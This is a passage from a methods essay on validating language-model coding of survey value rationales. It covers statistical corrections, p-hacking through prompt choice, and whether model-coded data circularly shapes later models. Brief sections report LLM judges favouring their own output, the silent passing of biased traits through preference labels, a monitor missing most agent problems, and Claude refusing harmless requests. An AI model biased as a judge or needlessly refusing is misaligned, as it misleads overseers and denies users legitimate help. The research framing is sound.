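Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from texts that people have coded. If people coded 200 random texts from each group, the corrected gap between A and B would be zero on average, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Comparing only the human codes for those 400 texts would give a margin of about 8 points, so this correction would be less precise than not using the model.

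*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions of an interactive evaluation separately in this way. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to support a conclusion. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the margins grow wider with a poor coder because the denominator of the formula approaches zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both .60, the denominator is .20, so an error of one point in the observed share becomes an error of five points in the corrected share.

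The Rogan-Gladen correction is most useful when the error rates come from earlier work and nobody can code the new texts by hand, but it requires the rates to be the same on the new texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 pairs of review comments, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and listed the assumption of constant rates as a limitation. For value rationales, it would be risky to apply error rates from one language or survey question to another.

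### How often do conclusions change?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model coding leads to a different conclusion from human coding. They took 37 coding tasks from published social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models code the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

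They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category is more common in one set of texts than in another, for example in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each model's labels. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a significant difference that the human labels showed, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

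The overall error rate is half the sum of the three rates in the table, so hypotheses with a difference in the human labels get the same total weight as those without one.

| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

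The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. The smallest models did so in about half, which is hardly better than random labels. Random labels rarely differ between groups, so they miss nearly all real differences but produce few false ones. GPT-4o produced three times as many false differences as random labels, probably because its errors were more common in some groups of texts than in others.

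Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in the right direction, the size of that difference was off by 41% on average. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and framing. None of the tasks used value rationales, but coding values is probably more like coding ideology than detecting humour.

### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

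Prompts had little effect on the average error rate. In a regression that Baumann and colleagues used to predict wrong conclusions, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. However, the regression explained only about 15% of the variance, and it distinguished prompts only by whether they included examples and how detailed they were. If a better prompt made the model more accurate, the regression attributed the benefit to accuracy rather than to the prompt.

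Someone who picks the model and prompt after seeing the results can often get the conclusion they want. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, it was possible to produce a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses that had none and to hide about 68% of the real differences.

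Prompts can have a small average effect and still produce these results, because each task had at least 90 combinations to choose from. Even if each combination had only a 5% chance of showing a false difference, independently of the others, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the 90 did. A developer who keeps adjusting the prompt until the table of values looks plausible is also selecting a prompt by its results, though in a milder way and perhaps without realizing it.

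### What the 31% depends on

Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as correct, so if a model reads a text correctly and the human coder doesn't, they count the difference as the model's error. That is a considerable assumption given the doubts about human labels, and they acknowledge that the true risk could be higher or lower. They removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the remaining labels more reliable but also excluded many of the ambiguous texts that a real study would have to code.

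Dallas Card raises further objections in the blog post *Language Model Hacking*. If the models are sometimes better than the original annotators, some of the "missed" differences may have been false findings in the human data. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting the texts artificially, for example by whether they contain a certain word, and that word might influence the model. This makes the hypotheses less interesting, but the same problem can arise in real comparisons, since groups of people do use different words.

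Card also thinks that some of the errors come from significance thresholds. If the p-value is .049 with human labels and .051 with a model's labels, the model's result counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are practically the same. Error rates were highest near the threshold but remained substantial far from it. Card would have made more use of random splits of the texts, because any association there is due to chance, whether or not the human labels are correct.

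The study found no correlation between a task's error rate and how well its human coders agreed. If this holds, researchers can't assume a model is safe to use just because people find the task easy. But many of the datasets have a Krippendorff's alpha of exactly 1, and Card finds it hard to believe that this measures agreement before coders discussed their differences. With so little variation in alpha, the study could have missed a real relationship.

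The study also doesn't show how often a second team of people would have reached different conclusions. Yue and Vance made a comparison of this kind by drawing samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and testing whether toxicity rose with reply depth, fell or did neither. A single crowd rater's labels led to a different answer from the other raters' majority in 15% to 37% of samples, but never to the opposite one. Haiku's labels led to a different answer from the raters' in 70% to 100% of samples, and to the opposite one in up to 48%. So some of the 31% may be ordinary disagreement between coders, but a model's labels can change the conclusion much more often than a second person's would.

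### Newer evidence

The models in Baumann and colleagues' study are now old, and newer ones may well make fewer errors on the same tasks. But Haiku 5.5 is recent, and all seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged "you" too often. Card describes a parallel study by Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and colleagues that also found results varied widely with the choice of model. Most estimates in that study were close together, but a few were extreme outliers.

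In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) used two tasks with known answers so that they didn't have to rely on human labels. The first was to estimate what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be zero. The second was to judge which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a result as a false finding if the model labeled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

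When a combination produced a false finding with one model, it usually did not produce one with the next model released (73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries). The researchers therefore propose that teams commit to their prompt and analysis before the model they will use exists. In their own preregistered test, six of seven false findings disappeared.

For the diaries, some of these findings were probably due to chance. The sample had only 100 pairs of days, and random guessing would reach 53% about three times in ten. Such a result would often disappear if the test were repeated with any model. Trying another model is still an easy check, and *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that switching models midway through a project could reverse its conclusion. But a finding that holds with both models may still be false, because different models share many of their mistakes.

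### Correcting a count with a random sample

A more reliable approach is to have people code a random sample of the same texts. Suppose a model codes 29% of a large collection of rationales as mentioning privacy. In a random sample of 500, the model codes 30% this way and people code 22%. The model's figure is 8 points too high in the sample, so the best guess is that it is also 8 points too high overall, and the corrected estimate is 21%.

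The same calculation can start from the human figure. The model codes a slightly larger share of texts as being about privacy in the sample than in the whole collection, so the human figure comes down by one point: 22 + (29 − 30) = 21.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It makes no assumption about how the model errs. If the model over-codes privacy, it should do so in the random sample too, apart from chance. A later version adds a weight for how much to rely on the model:

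estimate = human share in sample + weight × (model share overall − model share in sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the model and gives an estimate of 22%, while a weight of 1 gives 21%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, even if the model is biased, so researchers can choose the weight that gives the narrowest interval.

The model helps more when its codes match the human codes more closely. Suppose that people and the model both assign the privacy code to 94 of the 500 texts, only the model assigns it to 56, and only people assign it to 16. Kappa is then .63, somewhat higher than on PRISM. If the collection is large, the margins of error would be roughly as follows.

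| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human codes only | 22.0% | ±3.6 points |
| Weight of 1 | 21.0% | ±3.3 points |
| Best weight (.58) | 21.4% | ±2.8 points |

With the best weight, the model's labels reduce the margin of error about as much as having people code another 350 texts. That saves a useful amount of work, but the margin is still much closer to that of a sample of 500 texts than to what one might expect from many thousands.

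### Correcting comparisons between groups

Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, extends this idea to comparisons and regressions, such as whether older people ask for privacy more often. Researchers first train a small statistical model on the human-coded texts to predict the human code from the language model's label and other information, such as the writer's age. They then calculate a corrected value for every text:

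corrected value = prediction + (human code − prediction) / probability of selection

Texts that people did not code keep their predicted value. Suppose the prediction for a text is .3 and people code one text in 20, so the probability of selection is .05. If the text is sampled and the human code is yes (1), its corrected value is .3 + .7/.05, or 14.3. If the human code is no (0), the value is .3 − .3/.05, or −5.7. Neither number makes sense for a single text, but each sampled text also stands for 19 others, and the average over many texts is right. In the example with groups A and B, the corrected averages would both be close to 20% if the sample included enough texts from each group.

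Confidence-driven inference, described in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024), uses the model's stated confidence to send human coders more of the texts it has probably miscoded. The calculation then gives less weight to texts that were more likely to be selected, so that the extra difficult texts don't distort the result. In tests on politeness, stance and bias, the method reduced the number of human codes needed by over 25%.

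All three methods require every text to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If a team checks only the texts a model has marked yes, it will find false positives but none of the texts the model missed. Interesting examples picked by hand can't be used for correction because their chances of selection are unknown.

The methods also treat the human codes as correct. If a second person had coded the same 500 rationales and found privacy in 30% of them, the corrected estimate would have been 29% instead of 21%. On PRISM, where the two human coders often disagreed, the choice of coder could matter more than the margin of error. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, suggest having an expert decide the codes for a random part of the sample, where texts that coders disagree on are more likely to be selected. The expert's decisions are used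 to correct the human codes, which are then used to correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the texts that the expert had coded. The method makes the codes consistent with one expert's reading, which may not be what the writers meant.

### The price in missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available still led to false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. However, these corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix of labels.

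Correcting for the model's coding errors makes real differences harder to detect, and most of this loss is probably unavoidable. The uncorrected analysis detects more of them partly because it treats the model's labels as error-free and so underestimates its uncertainty. With only 100 human codes, 50 per group, a comparison based on those codes alone would miss a true difference between 20% in one group and 35% in the other more than half the time. Adding labels from a good model can improve on this, but can't make the estimate as precise as several thousand human codes would.

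More surprisingly, human labels alone did better on average than the corrected combinations. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%. Those labels were correct by definition, so all of these errors came from using a smaller sample. This makes the 31% for the best models less striking, because even perfect coding of 1,000 texts would have led to a wrong conclusion in about a fifth of cases.

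In theory, adding the model's labels with a proper correction should usually make estimates more accurate. Card wonders whether a few unusual cases distorted the average, but also reports that Yang and colleagues found design-based supervised learning beneficial only once there were about 800 to 1,000 human labels. By contrast, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports that the corrections generally gave more accurate estimates than the same expert labels alone, although design-based supervised learning did worse on a dataset about misinformation. Researchers can calculate the human-only estimate without collecting more labels, so they should report it alongside the corrected one.

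The size of the collection also affects whether the model is worth using. One person coded all of PRISM by hand, but doing the same for Anthropic's interviews would be hard.

### Shares, rankings and rare views

How much these errors matter in alignment depends on how a developer uses the codes. Developers need accurate shares to claim that a certain percentage of people want something, to test whether most people support a change to a model specification, or to compare countries. For example, Anthropic reported that negative views of AI were about 11 points more common in Western Europe than in sub-Saharan Africa. If a quarter of people in both regions really held negative views, the false positive rate would have to be about 15 points higher in Western Europe to create the whole gap. That would be a large difference, but a difference of 5 points could account for a third of the gap.

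A developer who is picking the most common requests for a short constitution, or deciding which problem to work on first, needs only a ranking. Over-coding does little harm to a ranking if it affects all categories about equally. For example, the model's over-coding on PRISM hardly changed which ten categories were most frequent.

A model that codes some categories less accurately than others can change their ranking. Suppose 14% of people want brevity and 10% want privacy, and the model has a sensitivity of .85 for both. If its specificity is .97 for brevity and .88 for privacy, it will report 14.5% for brevity and 19.3% for privacy. In Yue and Vance's data, 74 pairs of news sites clearly differed in how toxic their comments were, based on the raters' labels, and Haiku reversed the order of 16 of those pairs. Human coding is most useful for categories that are close together in the ranking,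 particularly around the cut-off for inclusion.

For other uses, a rare view matters even if only one person raises it. A developer looking for gaps in a specification wants to know that someone mentioned a danger or an unusual need, and it hardly matters whether 0.2% or 0.4% of people did. Suppose 20 of 10,000 rationales mention such a danger. A model with a sensitivity of .85 and a specificity of .95 would find 17 of them and wrongly mark about 500 others. The reported share would be far too high, but a person could read all the marked rationales and find the 17.

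For this purpose, low sensitivity is a much bigger problem than false positives. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that checked conversations with AI agents and caught only about a fifth of the known types of problem. It flagged nothing for one type, and no statistical correction can recover a share from a count of zero. The Rogan-Gladen correction can even remove a rare view that the model found. With GPT-5.4's specificity in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the correction reduces any observed share below 3.2% to zero.

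Having people check a random sample doesn't help much either. If 20 of 10,000 rationales mention the danger, a sample of 500 will contain one of them on average, and more than a third of the time it will contain none. It would be better to tell the model to mark every borderline case and have a person read those cases, even though this makes the model's counts less accurate.

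## Is it circular to use models to interpret data meant to align models?

It can be circular, because a model's leanings could pass into its codes and from there into the next model, but researchers have good evidence only for the first step. People also use "circular" for several different problems, some of which can arise even if no developer trains on the codes.

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

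1. Model coders have leanings that come from their training.
2. Those leanings affect the codes they assign.
3. Developers use the codes to decide how the next model should behave.
4. The next model therefore inherits the leanings, and its developer presents them as public opinion.

### Do model coders have leanings?

Models answer questions about values in a fairly distinctive way. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put about 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They converted both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The models clustered closely, mostly outside the range of the human groups. The two most dissimilar countries were .484 apart on the study's measure of distance, and most models were further than that from their closest country.

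It is less clear which values models favour, and the answer evidently depends on how researchers ask. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that models lean towards universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and against power and achievement. But in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the human type closest to most of the large commercial models scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

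*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the leanings come from training. The researchers studied ten reward models, which score a chatbot's responses while developers train it. Some were built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every word in its vocabulary. For the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten top-scoring words concerned relationships, such as "love", and none concerned individual goals, such as "freedom". For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned individual goals. The underlying models showed the same difference before any preference training, and so did reward models that the researchers trained themselves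 on identical preference data.

The objection that a model has no fixed opinions to pass on is only partly right, because a model's answers can vary a lot and still differ from people's on average. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that the political stance of a model's answers moves towards the one conveyed by the user's wording and stated ideology. A model coder might likewise drift towards each participant's view, which would cause errors but not a constant bias in one direction. However, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 92% of the distance between models and human groups to differences in average scores.

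### Do the leanings affect the codes?

A coder's opinions need not affect the coding. Someone who dislikes religion can still recognize a religious wish.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested this by having models label 10,000 statements as hate speech or not while playing characters with extreme political views. The largest model, Llama 3.1 (70B), labelled 36.7% as hate speech when it played left-wing libertarians and 31.5% when it played right-wing authoritarians. Its accuracy was almost the same in both roles, at 77.9% and 78.9%, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the five-point difference in the share labelled as hate speech. The characters also tended to play down hate speech against their political opponents.

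A five-point gap is small for characters chosen from opposite extremes, and the gaps were smaller for the other two text models. An ordinary model presumably falls somewhere between those extremes. Playing a character also means following instructions, which may not work the same way as a leaning from training.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* tested models as coders of political stance and found that all of them softened strong judgments towards neutral. Some models also avoided harmful labels, while others applied them too often. The softening is probably more relevant to value rationales than the role-playing experiment is. A model could code a participant who insists that AI must never take sides in politics as having a mild preference for balance.

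However, the values a model favours are a poor guide to the values it will over-code. Models reportedly favour universalism, but those tested by Chetvergov and colleagues recognized fewer than half of the universalism texts. A link between favouring and over-coding is more plausible for security, which Kostina and colleagues' models assigned too often. The second premise is therefore plausible for some values and wrong for others, and researchers can only find out which by checking the codes that models assign.

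### Story morals by people and by models

*Lessons Without Borders?* is often relevant to this argument because models wrote some of the texts and also coded them. The two models coded the 588 human-written morals described earlier and 392 that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for the same stories, using Schwartz's ten values for both sets. The averages in the last three columns are sums of the study's published percentages for each value.

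| Coder | No value found, human-written | No value found, model-written | Values per moral, people | Values per moral, GPT-4o | Values per moral, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% | 0.83 | 1.74 | 1.22 |
| Gemini | 4.8% | 0.1% | 2.41 | 2.91 | 2.82 |

(The 0.1% can't be exact, because a single moral out of 392 would be 0.3%. Whether the true number is zero or one hardly matters.)

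Both coders found values in almost every model-written moral but more often found none in human-written ones. Models may recognize values more easily when a model has put them into words, or the human morals may express fewer values.

The difference between the human and GPT-4o morals seems real. For one Dutch detective story, people wrote morals such as "Even an old hand can make a mistake," which arguably expresses none of Schwartz's values. GPT-4o wrote that "the protection of honor and family always takes precedence," and used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals for that story. A human coder would probably find more values in GPT-4o's morals too.

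Some evidence suggests that people do this with other texts. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked survey participants how drone operators should handle their data, and two researchers coded the answers by hand. They found a median of four themes in the answers of participants suspected of using a language model and one in the others. The suspected answers were also longer, with a median of 31 words against 12, which may be the main reason they contained more themes.

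Simple self-preference does not explain the pattern well. GPT-4o found more values in its own morals than in Gemini's, but Gemini also found slightly more in GPT-4o's morals than in its own. An appendix to the study lists o4-mini, another OpenAI model, as the coder, so GPT-4o may not have been coding its own work.

The size of the gap between human and model texts is much less certain than its direction. When Gemini replaces GPT-4o as the coder of the same human-written morals, the share coded as having no value falls by 31 points, nearly as much as the 33-point gap between human and model texts under GPT-4o's coding.

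How the researchers selected texts may also have widened the gap. To keep out answers written with AI, they replaced the roughly 12% of human morals that closely resembled the models' morals. Some of these were probably written without AI, and removing them made the human set less like the models' set. Putting the discarded morals back did not change the study's results on similarity of meaning, but the researchers do not describe a similar check for the value codes.

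Nobody coded the values by hand, so the study can't separate bias from a real difference. It probably found some of each. If people coded both sets without knowing who wrote what, the remaining gap would be a reasonable estimate of the real difference.

### From the codes to the next model

The third premise is true of some projects, but only loosely. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposed changes before adopting any, and Anthropic says only that its interviews inform how it builds Claude. A bias that leaves the ranking of requests unchanged would also have no effect on a short list of principles.

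Other routes are harder for people to inspect. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased model judge can pass its traits to a neutral model just through its choices between pairs of responses.

If the underlying model's leanings persist through preference training, as the experiments on reward models suggest, the next model will get many of its leanings from its general training data, whatever the coded rationales contain. A small bias in the codes might then make little difference, but accurate codes might also fail to remove an existing leaning. A developer could then wrongly describe the resulting model as reflecting what participants asked for.

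A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates when feedback would matter. A coder's tilt is the number of percentage points by which it overstates the demand for cautious AI. Suppose that in each round, a fraction k of this tilt passes to the next model, which becomes the next coder. Each round also adds a fixed error e, perhaps because the codebook defines caution too broadly.

next tilt = k × current tilt + e

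If k is below 1, the tilt settles at e/(1 − k). With an error of 2 points per round and no tilt at the start, it develops as follows.

| k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | never |

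If k is 1 or more, the tilt grows without limit in the formula, though a real share can't exceed 100%. A k that high would mean each round passes on the whole tilt or amplifies it, which seems unlikely when staff edit the proposals and most of the training data comes from elsewhere. If k is 0.1, the loop adds only 0.2 points to an error that would be 2 points without it, so a developer should worry about ordinary coding errors and hardly at all about circularity.

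OpenAI, Anthropic, and Bell and colleagues have not published estimates of k. A developer could estimate it by adding a known tilt to one copy of the codes, training a model on each copy, and measuring how differently the two models code the same texts. Assuming a constant error is also pessimistic, because errors that change direction between rounds would partly cancel out.

### When a model checks its own kind of work

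Three other problems are also called circularity. A model may check codes that it or a similar model assigned, participants may have used a model to write their answers, and a company's model may classify opinions about that company's products. Each can distort a study even without a second round of training.

Much of the evidence on checking comes from studies of self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. The models then ranked all the answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. So that a model would not appear biased just because it wrote good answers, the researchers compared the rank it gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight ranked their own answers higher than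 the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

The bias persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. It shrank by about 0.09 places when they revealed who wrote each answer, so the models were probably not favoring familiar names. More likely, a model applies the same standard when it writes answers and when it judges them.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that many earlier studies overstated self-preference. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may simply be unable to tell which is right. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges chose the replacement nearly as often as their own answer, and only about 10% of the measured self-preference remained after correcting for this. Most of the models tested are now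 old, and the larger ones tended to show more of the remaining bias. Uncertainty could also account for some of the 1.22 places in the medical study, since that study did not make the same comparison.

Bias and simple error cause much the same problem when a model checks its own codes. A model that misreads "don't lecture me" as a request for truthfulness will probably approve that code on review. Favouritism towards its own style may be less of a problem, because a list of categories has hardly any style to recognize. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, and self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. But judges scored a selection higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was another's, even if the label was false. Researchers who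 use a model as a checker should therefore at least hide where the codes came from.

### Answers that a model helped to write

If participants ask a chatbot to write their rationales, even a perfectly accurate coder will record the chatbot's values as the participants' own. How often participants do this depends greatly on the platform and on what researchers count as chatbot use.

The best evidence on how often participants in online studies use AI to complete them comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 participants with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly and took paid studies on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once,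 but only 1% of submissions showed signs of such help, with no detectable increase over time. Twenty-one participants accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The 1% figure is reassuring, but it is probably too low for value rationales. Of the assisted submissions, 55.1% involved help with subjective answers, such as attitudes or preferences. About 57.5% involved free text, or just under 0.6% of all submissions, but that total includes submissions to studies that asked for no free text. If only one study in five had an open question, the rate among those studies would be about 3%. The researchers also did not see the workers' use of other chatbots. However, they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who may cheat more than the average participant.

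Self-reports are higher because people report whether they have ever used a language model. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% said they had used one to help with open-ended questions. The rate per answer could still be low, as the difference between 68% of workers and 1% of submissions shows.

Xu and Malkin looked for signs of AI use in a single survey, mainly by recording when participants copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere. They flagged four of 50 participants (8%) in the basic version on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform for paid online tasks. They also flagged one person in a longer Prolific version and nobody in a Prolific version that asked participants not to use AI, bringing the Prolific total to five out of 150. They had no proof of who had used a model, but the difference between the platforms is too large to be an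 artefact of their method.

A related worry is software that completes a whole survey with no person involved. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers can't test. The lead author suspects the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, not modern chatbots, because their quality was so poor.

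A small share of assisted answers can disproportionately affect a count of codes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 participants use a model, and their answers receive four codes each while everyone else's receive one, the medians Xu and Malkin found. Those 3% of participants supply 120 of 1,090 codes, or 11%. The assisted answers also differ in content. In the drone survey, a wish to have one's data deleted made up 29.6% of the themes in ordinary answers and 11.1% in those suspected of being assisted. Counting each code as a share of its writer's total would remove the extra weight, but not the difference in content.

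AI-assisted answers are hard to detect when they are short. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that most detectors are meant for long texts, and finds that patterns across all of a person's answers can help. The risk of losing payment is currently little deterrent. Among AI-assisted submissions to studies whose instructions prohibited AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 for which a payment decision had been made, and all 60 were paid.

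A model can also shape answers that participants write themselves. Many people in Anthropic's interviews mentioned deeper hopes only after Claude asked follow-up questions. Those hopes may well have been real, but an interviewer that asked about risks at the same point would have collected different rationales. Checking the coding would not reveal this effect.

### A company's model and opinions about the company

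In Anthropic's interviews, Claude both questioned the company's users and classified their answers. Suppose a user complained that Claude refuses harmless requests, and Claude coded this as support for caution. The error would make Anthropic look better even if nobody trained a model on the result.

In a closely related case, Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, Claude classified the values it had expressed in 308,210 conversations. Anthropic concluded that the model was broadly living up to the company's aims, such as being helpful and honest, but warned that a Claude coder might be biased towards finding behaviour close to its own principles. The coder did find some unwelcome values, including "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic thinks most likely came from users who had tricked the model into ignoring its rules. This shows that the method can produce unflattering results, but it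 doesn't show how many unwelcome values the coder missed.

The best defence is that a company needs to know what its customers dislike, and would gain little from a coder that hid it. The most common concern in the 81,000 interviews was an unflattering one, that AI is unreliable. Still, a company can want accurate results and have a model that does not produce them. Research on self-preference does not settle whether models are biased in favour of their makers, because revealing the author weakened the bias in the medical study, while labels alone created one in the study of selections. An easy and direct test would be to change only the company's name in a set of complaints and compare the codes.

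Using another company's model as the coder would remove this suspicion, but the original company's staff would still write the questions, define the categories and decide which results to publish.

### Four replies to the argument

Human coding isn't neutral either, because coders and the people who write codebooks have values too. Schwartz's ten values leave out a request for accurate output whether a person or a model applies them. But one model can apply the same bias to every text in a collection, while the leanings of a thousand human coders vary. A person's values also don't normally come from the previous round of codes, so human coding keeps k low. That advantage shrinks if the coders have already seen a model's codes, as the first PRISM coder had. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which showing people a model's labels made them less accurate when the model was wrong.

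Researchers can address the second premise by correcting the counts with a random sample that people have coded independently, or by training the model on human codes. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels of political news. Models without such training generally got the direction of an effect right but overstated its size, and training them on human labels brought the estimates back to the scale found with human labels. Neither method helps if a chatbot wrote the answers, because the human coders would be coding the chatbot's views. A sample also corrects only the step it covers, so a model that later merges the categories or rewrites them as principles can reintroduce the tilt.

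Using models from other developers avoids the conflict of interest and the simplest kind of self-checking, but it doesn't remove the shared mistakes that weakened majority votes among models from different companies. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judge models favoured models that function similarly to them. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) warns that models with similar training data may share a preference for text that is predictable to them, including text written by people.

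The toy calculation shows roughly how much an outside model could help. Suppose two developers code with each other's models. If both processes add the same error in the same direction, the tilt still settles at e/(1 − k), so the exchange doesn't help. If their errors are equal but opposite, each tilt settles at only e/(1 + k) in its own direction. With an error of 2 points and a k of 0.5, each tilt would be about 1.3 points instead of 4. The Gemma and Llama results suggest that some leanings differ between developers, but the tight clustering of models on Schwartz's values suggests that many are shared.

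Asking respondents to check the results addresses the argument's conclusion, because a developer can hardly present a leaning as public opinion if the public has rejected it. But people may approve a summary for its wording. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, participants consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by other people, including people from their own culture. A well-written principle could likewise win approval without being what anyone had asked for. Respondents also can't easily object to what a summary leaves out. If the coder missed someone's request for privacy, that person will see a list of reasonable principles and may well accept it, unless the researchers show them their own answer again and ask what is missing.

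## How should a validation study be designed?

A validation study should compare the model's codes with those of several people who have coded the same texts independently. It should make this comparison separately for each code and language in the results, because a model can identify common values well in English and still miss a rare one in Turkish. The researchers should decide beforehand how much agreement is enough.

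Suppose a developer has 50,000 value rationales, 10,000 from each of five countries with different languages, and wants to compare the countries on 30 value codes. (All numbers about this project are invented.) There is not much precedent for coding in languages other than English. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on coding with language models and found that about 75% of the studies used only English texts.

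### Writing and piloting the codebook

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, distinguish whether a definition captures the concept from whether the model applies the definition correctly. A single agreement score can conflate the two. A model can draft many definitions of privacy, but Dell and Rambachan argue that it can't determine which one answers the researchers' question. People should therefore make the final decisions about the codebook, even if a model helps to write it.

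*An AI-powered research assistant in the lab*, a tutorial by Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues (2026), shows one way to divide the work. GPT-4 proposed 11 categories for 3,183 personal goals that people in Colombia had described in Spanish. Three evaluators, a mix of research assistants and language models, flagged some of these categories as overlapping, so the researchers merged language learning with education and entrepreneurship with career development. For the test, they added an "Orphans" category for goals that made sense but fit nowhere else.

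There were no orphans in a test of 150 goals, but up to about 2% of all goals could still be orphans, or up to about 1,000 texts in a collection of 50,000. The developer should therefore keep a category for orphans when the model codes the whole collection.

A model's explanations can also expose unclear definitions. In *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues had two researchers and GPT-4o search ten interview segments for relationships built on a shared interest in the arts. The model counted a friendship with a school janitor over poetry, which both researchers had missed, and they widened the definition to include it. After three rounds of revision, the researchers and the model agreed on all ten segments. On 100 new segments, the model found 45 of the 51 that the researchers had marked but also wrongly marked 12 to 14 others, depending on the run.

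The perfect score on the pilot was clearly too optimistic, so the developer should exclude all pilot texts from the test, along with any examples used in the prompt. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had three models sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys into 22 categories. One version of their prompt contained 22 real answers, which they did not remove from the test. This can hardly have mattered among 5,072 answers, but if a test has only ten texts about privacy and two are in the prompt, the score for privacy will be too high.

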